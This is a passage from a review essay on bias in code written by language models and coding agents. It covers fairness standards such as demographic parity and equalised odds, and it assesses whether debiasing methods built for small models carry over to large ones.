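*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) reports a small experiment that did train the classifiers. Two agents that build pipelines, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, were given over 17,000 skin images labeled with skin tone and a plain request from a dermatologist for a model that tells malignant lesions from benign ones. Each agent made seven attempts. About half of MLZero's pipelines used skin tone as an input to the classifier, while none of AIDE's used that column.

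Richter and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin, and measured how much better each one did on its best skin-tone group than on its worst. They did the same for classifiers from three further versions of the request, which asked for fairness in increasing detail. AIDE's gap was smaller than MLZero's, but both agents did much worse than the best pipeline written by experts. The experts had used the skin-tone labels during training to check accuracy for each group and keep the version of the classifier with the best balance, but had not given the classifier the labels as an input. AIDE's first seven pipelines would have got a perfect score on Bui and colleagues' test, yet the experts' classifier was fairer. The experiment covered only two agents and one medical task, with seven attempts per request, so it can't establish a general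 rate, but it supports the objection to fairness through unawareness.

### Whether larger models are less biased

In the 2023 tests with loaded function names, larger models showed more bias in both model families that came in several sizes. CodeGen's bias rose from 9.36% at 350 million parameters to 45.15% at 2.7 billion and 62.65% at 6.1 billion, and InCoder's rose from 23.52% at 1.3 billion to 32.55% at 6.7 billion. The largest CodeGen model was also better at programming, solving 26% of a standard set of problems at the first attempt, compared with 13% for the smallest. If the prompt sets up a prejudiced pattern, a model that is better at continuing patterns will produce more prejudiced code, so these figures may measure competence as much as bias.

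Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison using neutral requests and the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. This time the smallest model was the most biased for both conditional statements and pipelines. The 14-billion-parameter model was the least biased, and the gap between the two kinds of code remained at every size.

Model sizes rank differently by bias rate in the next generation of the same family. In Sun and colleagues' tests without reasoning, the bias rate was 60% for Qwen3 8B, 71% for the 14B model and 56% for the 32B model. With reasoning switched on, the rates were 64%, 59% and 7%. The 32B model's drop to 7% may not mean its code was fairer, because the code's quality score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.47. The script that measures bias looks for rules that award points, so it would count a program as fair if the program was too broken or incomplete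 to contain such rules.

A model's size alone therefore does little to predict how often its code is biased, so a team choosing between two versions of a model would have to test both on its own kind of task.

### Old models and missing tests

Most of these figures describe models that few developers would now choose. Codex dates from 2021, and Huang and colleagues' five models from 2023. Rabbi and colleagues published in 2026, but their versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku are from January and March 2024. The newest model in the studies of explicit rules or pipelines is GPT-5 Mini, from August 2025. Bui and colleagues included it in their main comparison but left it out of the follow-up tests to save money. They tested no open reasoning models, which they acknowledge as a gap.

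None of the studies tested the models of late 2026, such as the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Newer models may well be less biased, but the results so far show no steady trend to extrapolate. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 showed more age bias than GPT-3.5 Turbo (39.52% against 23.95%). The models that Bui and colleagues tested, most of them from 2024 and 2025, still used sensitive attributes in most of the programs they wrote.

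The companies that train the models could fill this gap. With each major release, they publish a system card that reports the model's capabilities and safety test results. A recent card from Anthropic lists three evaluations under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and quality, and reports results for six models.

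All three evaluations test what a model says in conversation, not the code it writes. A model could pass all of them and still write a credit classifier that uses race as an input.

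## Debiasing methods built for small models

Debiasing is any change to data, training, a model, a prompt or an output that aims to reduce bias. Researchers developed most of the established methods for classifiers and small language models, before AI could write useful code. Some methods change the training data, some change the training procedure, and others change the finished model's decisions, so what a developer needs depends on the method.

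### Standards of group fairness

A counterfactual test compares two versions of one person. Group fairness standards compare whole groups instead, and require equal outcome rates or equal error rates across them. Let A be an applicant's group (0 or 1), let Y be the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay a loan), and let Ŷ be the classifier's decision (1 if it approves the loan). Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

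Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give two objections to this standard. A bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the applicants of one group and carelessly among those of the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups repay at different rates, a bank that predicted every repayment correctly would violate it. They propose equalised odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

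Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalised odds requires that people who would repay (y = 1) have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and that the same holds for people who would default (y = 0). Equal opportunity is a weaker standard that keeps only the condition for y = 1. Perfect predictions always satisfy equalised odds, but the standard depends on a trustworthy record of Y. In hiring data, "hired" usually records a manager's decision, not whether the applicant could do the job.

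These standards also don't account for why groups differ. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary societies. In one, the most accurate credit score uses race, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which determines repayment and differs by race. Most people would object more to the first score. Yet race, score and repayment have the same joint statistics in both societies, so no test based on those three variables can distinguish the two societies. The researchers therefore recommend such tests for finding possible discrimination, not for proving that a system is fair.

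### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing changes how much each example counts during training. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes it for data with two groups and two outcomes. Suppose a firm hired 40 of 60 male applicants (67%) and 10 of 40 female applicants (25%). A classifier trained on these records would probably learn to prefer men.

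The method first calculates how common each combination of sex and outcome would be if the two were unrelated. The firm hired half of all applicants, and 60% of applicants were men, so hired men would make up 30% of the records (0.6 × 0.5). They actually make up 40%. Holistic AI, which includes the method in its fairness software, gives the weight as the expected share divided by the observed share, so hired men get a weight of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

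| Applicants | Number | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |

In the weighted records, 30 of 60 men and 20 of 40 women were hired, which is 50% of each group. Misclassifying a hired woman during training now counts 2.7 times as much as misclassifying a hired man.

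Kamiran and Calders also describe a method called massaging, which, unlike reweighing, changes the labels. In this example it would relabel ten rejected women as hired and ten hired men as rejected, using a preliminary classifier to find the borderline cases. In their experiments, massaging and a form of resampling that also focuses on borderline cases gave the best results, reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

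Equal hiring rates in the weighted records do not guarantee equal rates in the classifier's predictions, because other attributes may still separate men from women. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a classifier reproduces the records perfectly, closing the gap while hiring the same number of people lowers its accuracy by at least 2 × (share of men) × (share of women) × (gap in hiring rates). For the firm above, that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.417, or 20 percentage points. But accuracy here means agreement with the firm's past decisions, and if those were discriminatory, some of the disagreement is an improvement. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

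Reweighing requires that every training example have a labelled outcome and a known sensitive attribute, such as sex, and that the developer be able to retrain the classifier. The finished classifier doesn't need the sensitive attribute as an input.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) balances text by adding edited copies of sentences, since ordinary text has no gender column that a developer could use for reweighing. Given a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", a program finds sentences that contain a listed word and adds copies with the word swapped. For example, it copies a sentence about a doctor and his syringe as one about a doctor and her syringe. The developer then trains the model further on the enlarged text, in which "doctor" appears as often with "she" as with "he".

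Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) summarize several versions of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. Two-sided CDA trains the model on both the original sentences and their word-swapped copies, while one-sided CDA uses only the copies. A third version swaps words at random without adding any sentences. Developers have also used CDA for attributes other than gender, such as religion, for example by replacing "church" with "mosque".

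Mechanically swapping gendered words can produce odd text, such as "he gave birth in March". Parihar and colleagues argue that swapped sentences differ so much from a model's original training text that training on them damages its general command of language. In their version, a larger model rewrites each swapped sentence with more context, and a filter discards the results that are most ambiguous to the smaller model. Swapping takes more work in French and other languages with grammatical gender, because changing a noun can mean changing its article and adjectives too.

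CDA needs no labelled outcomes or records about individual people. It assumes that the developer can continue training the model and that the attribute appears in the text as words with clear counterparts. Gender fits the second assumption better than race, which a text may reveal only through a name or a dialect, but the usual word lists cover only two genders.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a version in which a predictor estimates an outcome, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A second model, the adversary, receives the predictor's output and predicts the person's sex from it. If the adversary succeeds, the output must contain information about sex, and training then adjusts the predictor to make the adversary fail.

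At each step, the procedure moves the predictor's parameters in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's error, L_A is the adversary's, and ∇ marks the direction in which an error grows fastest as the predictor's parameters change. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes any part of that change that would affect the adversary, whose error might otherwise fall as the predictions improve. The third increases the adversary's error, and α sets how strongly.

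The fairness standard depends on what the adversary receives. If it receives only the prediction, training aims for demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, training aims for equalised odds, because the prediction then only has to avoid revealing information about sex beyond what the true outcome already reveals.

A small artificial example by Zhang and colleagues shows how adversarial training differs from fairness through unawareness. The data contained a sensitive attribute r, equal to 0 or 1, and a measurement u that tended to be higher when r was 1. Ordinary training gave u and r equal positive weights of 0.7. Adversarial training for demographic parity gave u a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6, so the predictor subtracted what u revealed about r. Fairness through unawareness would have deleted r from the data and left u as a proxy for it.

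Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on the adult income data, this time aiming for equalised odds between men and women. Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| Error rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives (low earners classed as high) | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives (high earners classed as low) | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

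The gaps between men and women nearly disappeared, but high-earning women gained almost nothing. The classifier recognised 327 of the 590, up from 325. The gap in false negatives closed because it recognised only 1,840 of the 3,256 high-earning men, down from 2,062. Levelling down in this way satisfies equalised odds as well as an improvement for women would.

The training was also unstable. At first it often settled on something closer to demographic parity than equalised odds, and the researchers had to raise α gradually while shrinking each step. Their proof that the method meets the chosen standard assumes that both models converge and that the errors have a convenient mathematical shape, which they concede is untrue of most neural networks.

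Adversarial debiasing requires a labelled outcome and a known attribute for each training example, full control over training, and an output in a fixed form that the adversary can take as input. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) noted that earlier work had not applied the technique to large language models or to data without gender labels.

### Separate thresholds for each group

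A bank that buys its credit scores from another company can't retrain the model behind them, but it can still change the cut-off for approving loans. Hardt and colleagues show how to choose cut-offs using only past scores, outcomes and group membership.

Suppose the score is more accurate for group A than for group B (the figures are invented). With one cut-off for A, the bank approves 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default. To approve 80% of B's repayers, it must set a cut-off for B that also approves 40% of B's defaulters. The two cut-offs satisfy equal opportunity, since repayers in both groups have an 80% chance of a loan, but not equalised odds, because B's defaulters get loans more often than A's.

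To fix this without rejecting more repayers, the bank has to make its decisions about group A less accurate. It could set a stricter cut-off for A that approves 75% of repayers and 25% of defaulters, and then approve one in five of the refused applicants at random. It would then approve 80% of A's repayers (75 + 25/5) and 40% of A's defaulters (25 + 75/5), the same as in B. Hardt and colleagues prove that some mixture of cut-offs and chance like this is the best way to satisfy equalised odds with a given score. The resulting decisions can be no more accurate than the score allows for the group it predicts worst.

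"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated the cost of debiasing to a hypothetical lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. It assumed the lender would profit from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account.

| Rule for setting cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
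| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The single cut-off cost the lender almost nothing, but it made Black borrowers who would not default much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed that disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear the cost of the fairer rules, because it can reduce that cost by collecting better data and the applicants can't. The percentages come from a simulation of one lender and would change with the accuracy of the score and the profit on each loan.

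This method assumes a fixed numerical score and a reliable record of outcomes. The bank must also know each person's group, both when it sets the cut-offs and when it decides on a new applicant. Kamiran and Calders reject using group membership at the decision stage in their own methods. They consider it contradictory to use a sensitive attribute in a decision that is not supposed to depend on it, and they warn that a firm may be legally accountable for doing so.

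### Removing gender from word vectors

Language models represent words and passages as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "nurse" may end up closer to "she" than to "he". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and treated the result as a gender direction. They then removed the part of each neutral word's vector that lay along such directions, which eliminated the gender bias of those words by their measure.

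Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained in word vectors after debiasing. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors, trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of them, and had it predict the original bias of the other 4,000. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the untreated vectors and 50% for guessing. For a second debiasing method, which tries during training to confine gender to one number in each vector so that it can be removed, the classifier was right 96.5% of the time.

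The classifier could do this because the words had kept their other neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer near "she", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that real discrimination is likely to work through such associations between words, for instance when a CV classifier favours some stereotypically male words and extends the preference to others. They didn't test such a classifier, but their results show that the embeddings still contained the information it would need.

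Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) searches for gender information instead of assuming where it lies. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, begin by training a linear classifier, one that adds up the numbers in a vector with different weights, to predict gender. If w is its list of weights, scaled to length one, the method replaces every vector x with

x′ = x − (w · x)w

The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every word, so it can no longer separate words by gender. A new classifier may still detect gender elsewhere in the vector, so the method trains one on the altered vectors, removes the information it used, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The steps combine into a single matrix that a developer can apply to any new vector.

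After 35 rounds of INLP on a standard set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by people, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use.

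They also used INLP on a task with practical consequences, predicting which of 28 professions a person has from a short online biography. Among people in the same profession, a classifier based on BERT was more likely to be right about one gender than the other. INLP cut the typical gap from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy fell further when the attribute and the outcome were closely linked. To test this with tweet sentiment, they arranged the data so that 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in standard American English. INLP reduced the gap between the two groups from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy dropped from 84% to 67%.

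INLP assumes that the developer can read and change a model's internal vectors, has examples labelled with the attribute, and passes the vectors to a linear classifier afterwards. It doesn't require retraining the whole network. Later projection methods need fewer steps. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection worked about as well as INLP's repeated ones and disturbed the other information in the vectors less.

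### How well the methods worked on language models

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five methods on three masked models, including BERT, and on the smallest version of GPT-2, a causal model from 2019. Besides CDA and INLP, they tested SentenceDebias, which removes a gender direction from the vectors of whole sentences, and extra dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during further training. The fifth method, Self-Debias, prompts a model to write discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of words the prompt made more likely.

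The table gives their results for GPT-2 on StereoSet, where a stereotype score of 50 is neutral. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better; the figures are for the versions debiased for gender.

| Method | Gender score | Race score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65 | 58.90 | 30.2 |
| CDA | 64.02 | 57.31 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.35 | 57.50 | 37.4 |
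| INLP | 60.17 | 58.96 | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | 60.84 | 57.33 | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.05 | 56.43 | 65.5 |

SentenceDebias came closest to neutral but more than doubled the model's perplexity. Meade and colleagues note that a model choosing completions at random would score a perfect 50, so a lower stereotype score may only mean the model has become worse at language. CDA, the method most directly aimed at gendered words, made GPT-2's gender score slightly worse.

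Results for race and religion were less consistent than for gender. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that compares a stereotyped sentence with a nearly identical one about another group, INLP lowered BERT's gender score from 57.25 to 51.15 but raised its race score from 62.33 to 67.96. The test is small, with only 105 examples on religion, so single scores are unreliable. Self-Debias was the most dependable method overall and did little damage to language ability. However, it works only while a model is generating text and doesn't change the model's internal vectors, so it can't help a classifier that uses them.

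Debiasing had little effect on performance on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. GPT-2's average score was 73.0 before debiasing and between 72.6 and 74.2 after it. Meade and colleagues suggest that the models relearned whatever they needed during further training on each task. If so, they could also have relearned gender associations, but the study measured only task performance, not whether the models treated groups equally.

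Researchers still test new versions of these methods mostly on small models. Parihar and colleagues used five models, including BERT and GPT-2, and the newest was a Llama model with one billion parameters. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) used seven models with at most three billion parameters and got their best results on gender by combining their method with INLP. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to August 2024 in *Bias in Large Language Models* and concluded that the size and variety of the training data make it hard to remove bias at the training-data stage.

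*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2, an open model from 2023, alongside BERT and GPT-2. CDA lowered Llama 2's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 60.30 to 58.33, but its race score rose from 67.60 to 71.40. On StereoSet, its gender score also fell and its race score rose. Like the earlier studies, this one measured stereotypes in sentences and did not ask the models to write code.

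## Whether these methods transfer to large models

Most of the older debiasing methods need a fixed task, labelled outcomes, known groups or access to a model's internals, and users of a general-purpose coding model have few of these. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model cannot be made fair in general by any of the standards built for classifiers, and that better measurement would not change this. They describe their argument as conceptual, not mathematical, and accept that someone may still devise a standard that avoids the problem.

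Applied to code, the argument against transfer has six premises. The first three come from Anthis and colleagues.

1. A general-purpose model has no single task, population or outcome on which to equalise rates.
2. Nobody can cut sensitive attributes out of unstructured text.
3. Fair components do not add up to a fair system.
4. Findings about small models can reverse in large ones.
5. Retraining a large model is costly, and users of closed models cannot reach the weights (the model's parameters) or the activations.
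6. Code must still run, and swapping or deleting words can break it.

### No single task or population

Whether a model meets a group fairness criterion depends on the population it is used on. Suppose a rule approves a loan for anyone earning over $40,000. The rule satisfies demographic parity in a city where 60% of men and 60% of women earn that much, but violates it in a city where 70% of men and 50% of women do. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on.

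Developers can fit a model that predicts reoffending to one jurisdiction, but a language model is trained on text, which is not a table of people and does not define a population. The attributes that matter also change with the task. A lender should ignore gender, but someone drafting an email about a dispute may need the model to understand that gender was part of it, and a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Anthis and colleagues argue that debiasing a model against every attribute that is sensitive in some context would leave it with too little information to be useful for anything.

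All this is true of the coding model but much less true of the programs it writes. A loan function has one task, one outcome and, once a bank adopts it, one population. The bank can run it on past applicants and compute every rate that the group fairness standards compare. If the program trains a classifier, the bank can also debias that classifier with the older methods.

The older methods still perform well on such problems. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them, including adversarial training and the equalised-odds adjustment, with eight ways of prompting a language model to make the decision. The tasks were predicting income, reoffending and credit default. The prompts described each person in words and usually included a few labelled examples, which most of the prompting methods chose to balance groups or outcomes. On average, the older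 methods were 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures and 11% more accurate. Using stronger language models did not close the gap.

Earlier studies had reported better results from prompting. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to test sets in which every group and outcome was equally common, which is rare in real data. Switching to a balanced test set improved the language model's fairness scores by at least 36%. Training the model on all the data, instead of showing it a few examples, made it competitive with the older methods but not significantly fairer. The study did not involve generated code, but it suggests that a coding model would do better to write a conventional debiased classifier than a program that sends each applicant's details to a language model.

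Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating fairness in specific contexts, based on the actual use and its likely harms. This takes a lot of work because each new program needs its own test on its own applicants, and the company that trained the coding model cannot run these tests in advance. The company can report a bias rate over a set of benchmark tasks, but bias varies with the kind of task, and there is no natural mix of tasks to average over.

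### Sensitive attributes in text

Fairness through unawareness suits tabular data, where a developer can delete the gender column. Even then, outcomes can still differ by gender. When married couples noticed that Apple Card had given wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, responded that it did not use gender in its decisions.

Removing a sensitive attribute from text is harder than deleting a column from a table. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, has an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" leaves a broken sentence. Replacing it with "a country" fixes the grammar, but the reader can no longer infer that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Other clues are harder to find. Language models can guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts that state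 none of them. Outsiders also could not check a company's claim to have removed every clue from its training data, because companies publish so little about that data.

Decision code usually represents attributes such as race as columns again, so a program that uses race has to read a field such as `applicant.race`. Unawareness is therefore a workable requirement for many generated programs, despite the weaknesses described earlier. It makes no sense as a requirement for the model that writes them, because a coding model without any concept of sex could not write a report comparing men's and women's refusal rates.

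The premise holds in full only for programs that themselves read free text. For example, a hiring tool may pass each CV to a language model and sort applicants by the score it returns. The tool's code contains no gender field, but a CV that mentions captaining a women's rowing team still reveals the applicant's gender.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows how a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair on its own. For example, two advertisers might compete for the only advertising space on a web page. An employer bids for half of qualified men and half of qualified women. A seller of household goods bids for 20% of men and 60% of women, because women buy more of its products, and it outbids the employer whenever both want the same person (the percentages are invented). A qualified man then sees the job advertisement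 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8), and a qualified woman sees it 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4).

If the employer notices and bids more for women in general, it may restore equal overall rates but still miss mothers, whom the seller wants most. The employer could not detect this problem if it is not allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

In their second example, which involves no competition, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of admission to a college. In group A, half the applicants are certain to get in and half have a 50% chance, which also averages 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.25² = 93.75% in group B. In group A it is 100% for half and 75% for the other half, an average of 87.5%. Each decision satisfies demographic parity but the combined result violates it, even though no two applicants' chances differ more than they did before.

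Anthis and colleagues apply the point to products that combine several models. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of historical figures who had almost all been white men, and outsiders could not tell how the system had turned the text requests into those images.

One of two good replies comes from Dwork and Ilvento, who also show how to build fair systems from parts, sometimes from parts that look unfair. The web page could choose an advertiser by coin toss and show the advertisement only if that advertiser wants to reach the person. Qualified men and women would each see the job advertisement 25% of the time. The drawback is that the page would sometimes show no advertisement.

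The other reply is specific to code. The premise concerns rates and probabilities, while the strict counterfactual test checks whether a function's output changes when only the applicant's race does. Suppose two deterministic functions pass this test for every possible input, and the first sends its output to the second. The first function gives the same result for either race, so the second receives the same information and the final decision is the same. Code that is free of bias in this narrow sense therefore remains so when combined. In practice a test covers only some inputs, and proxies can still produce unequal rates, so a developer who cares about those rates has to test the assembled program.

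The evidence for the premise is stronger where several language models make a decision together. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had teams of three models discuss whether a person earned over $50,000 or would default on a loan. In one format, the models responded to each other from the start. In the other, they first drafted answers independently. The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three teams on the income task.

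| Team | Each model alone | The team, in the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

Discussion usually narrowed the gap slightly. The median team's gap was 3% smaller than its members' on income and 8% smaller on credit, but in one comparison in twenty the gap grew by at least 38%. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a team's bias from its members. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because each income test covered only 488 people, probably about a third of them women, so changing three or four answers about women could shift the gap by two percentage points. The largest increases, of up to tenfold, are relative to the starting gap, so a small absolute change can look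 huge when that gap is close to zero.

Combining models can also reduce bias in code. Rabbi and colleagues split programming among several model roles, as in a software team, and found less bias when the early roles correctly defined what the program should and should not consider.

### When findings about small models reverse

Several older methods reduce a model's intrinsic bias, which is bias in its internal representations or word probabilities. They aim to reduce downstream bias as a result, which is bias in the task the model is used for. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the idea behind this aim, that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). They named this idea the bias transfer hypothesis.

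They used RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, and fine-tuned it on the occupation task that Ravfogel and colleagues had used to test INLP, with the pronouns removed from the biographies. They measured intrinsic bias by the probabilities the model assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". They measured downstream bias by the difference in how often the classifier correctly identified the occupations of people whose biographies had used "she" and those whose biographies had used "he". Before fine-tuning, they changed the intrinsic bias by applying SentenceDebias at many strengths, adding random noise to the word vectors, or starting from a network with no pretraining.

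Debiasing hardly changed downstream bias. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even the networks without pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

In the unaltered model, intrinsic and downstream bias had a correlation of 0.43 for classifying biographies by occupation and 0.59 for detecting toxic comments. But the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. A 10% rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative success on those biographies. A reduction in intrinsic bias as large as the one SentenceDebias produced for "nurse" was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

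Pretraining still had some influence. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment containing identity terms such as "gay" from the toxicity data, bias fell only in networks without pretraining. RoBERTa labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, presumably because it appeared as an insult in the model's pretraining text.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers adapted four causal language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, by prompting alone, so the weights never changed. Each of 3,160 test sentences contained a pronoun and two occupations, and the model had to choose the occupation that the pronoun referred to. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either one. An occupation's bias score was the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and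 with a female one. The researchers computed this score from the model's raw next-token probabilities, and again from its answers to ordinary prompts, with and without worked examples.

Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On a separate question-answering test, the lowest correlation in any model was 0.99 for socioeconomic status and 0.98 for age, but only 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

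It is tempting to conclude that bias transfers in large models and not in small ones, but the two studies differ in too many other ways:

- Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and brings in new data with biases of its own, which can displace the old ones. Prompting does neither.
- Steed and colleagues compared two different things, pronoun probabilities and classification errors. Sivakumar and colleagues used one score and the same sentences throughout, which removes a source of noise. It also makes a high correlation easier to get, because both measurements put nearly the same question to the same model.
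- Steed and colleagues altered the intrinsic bias and watched for an effect. Sivakumar and colleagues only measured a correlation, and they make no claim about causes.

Nor does a high correlation mean that the amount of bias stays the same. In the 70-billion-parameter model, prompting cut the average bias score from 22.0% to 9.9%. The occupations that leaned male or female mostly still did so, but by less. (The published table gives identical results for two of the other models under one kind of prompt, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

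*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) combines parts of both designs. The researchers changed the intrinsic bias of causal language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them to predict income, employment and credit risk. To change the bias, they trained each model to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

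After fine-tuning, the debiased models were fairer than the originals in 23 of 27 comparisons, so some of the benefit carried over, though it was usually small. Debiasing had cut Llama's intrinsic gap by about 90%, but its equalised-odds gap on the income data fell only from 0.300 to 0.280, and on the small credit dataset the same gap grew from 0.130 to 0.240. The results fit Steed and colleagues' view that intrinsic bias matters less than the task data, but count against the stronger claim that it makes no difference.

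Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to large models in either direction. None of the three studies asked a model to write a program, so it is still unknown how well a coding model's stereotypes about nurses and surgeons predict bias in the hiring functions it writes.

### Cost and access

Almost no one can retrain a large model from scratch. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would take 288 years on a single V100 graphics processor. In their alternative, which took about five minutes, they fine-tuned two small models, one on stereotyped sentences and one on anti-stereotyped ones, and used the difference between the two models' word scores to adjust a larger model's choices.

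That comparison exaggerates the saving, because few debiasing methods require training from scratch. Fine-tuning the larger model directly took Tong and colleagues about 20 minutes. Their largest model had only about 3 billion parameters, but even then they ran out of memory and had to train a small set of added parameters instead. Fine-tuning costs more for larger models, but a company that can afford to train a coding model can afford to fine-tune it.

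A customer of a closed model sees only the text it produces and sometimes the probabilities of its most likely tokens, so they cannot use reweighing, augmentation, adversarial training or projection, which all need access to the training process or the activations. Tong and colleagues' technique avoids retraining the large model, but it needs the model's score for every token in its vocabulary, and the small models it uses must share that vocabulary.

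When a closed model is used as a classifier, its probabilities can be enough to apply standard fairness algorithms. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*. To make income predictions fair across races, they removed race from the records and asked the model three multiple-choice questions about each person: whether the person's income is above $50,000, which race is likely if it is above that amount, and which race is likely if it isn't. They used labelled examples to correct the model's probabilities, then trained a small classifier on the corrected numbers under a chosen fairness standard.

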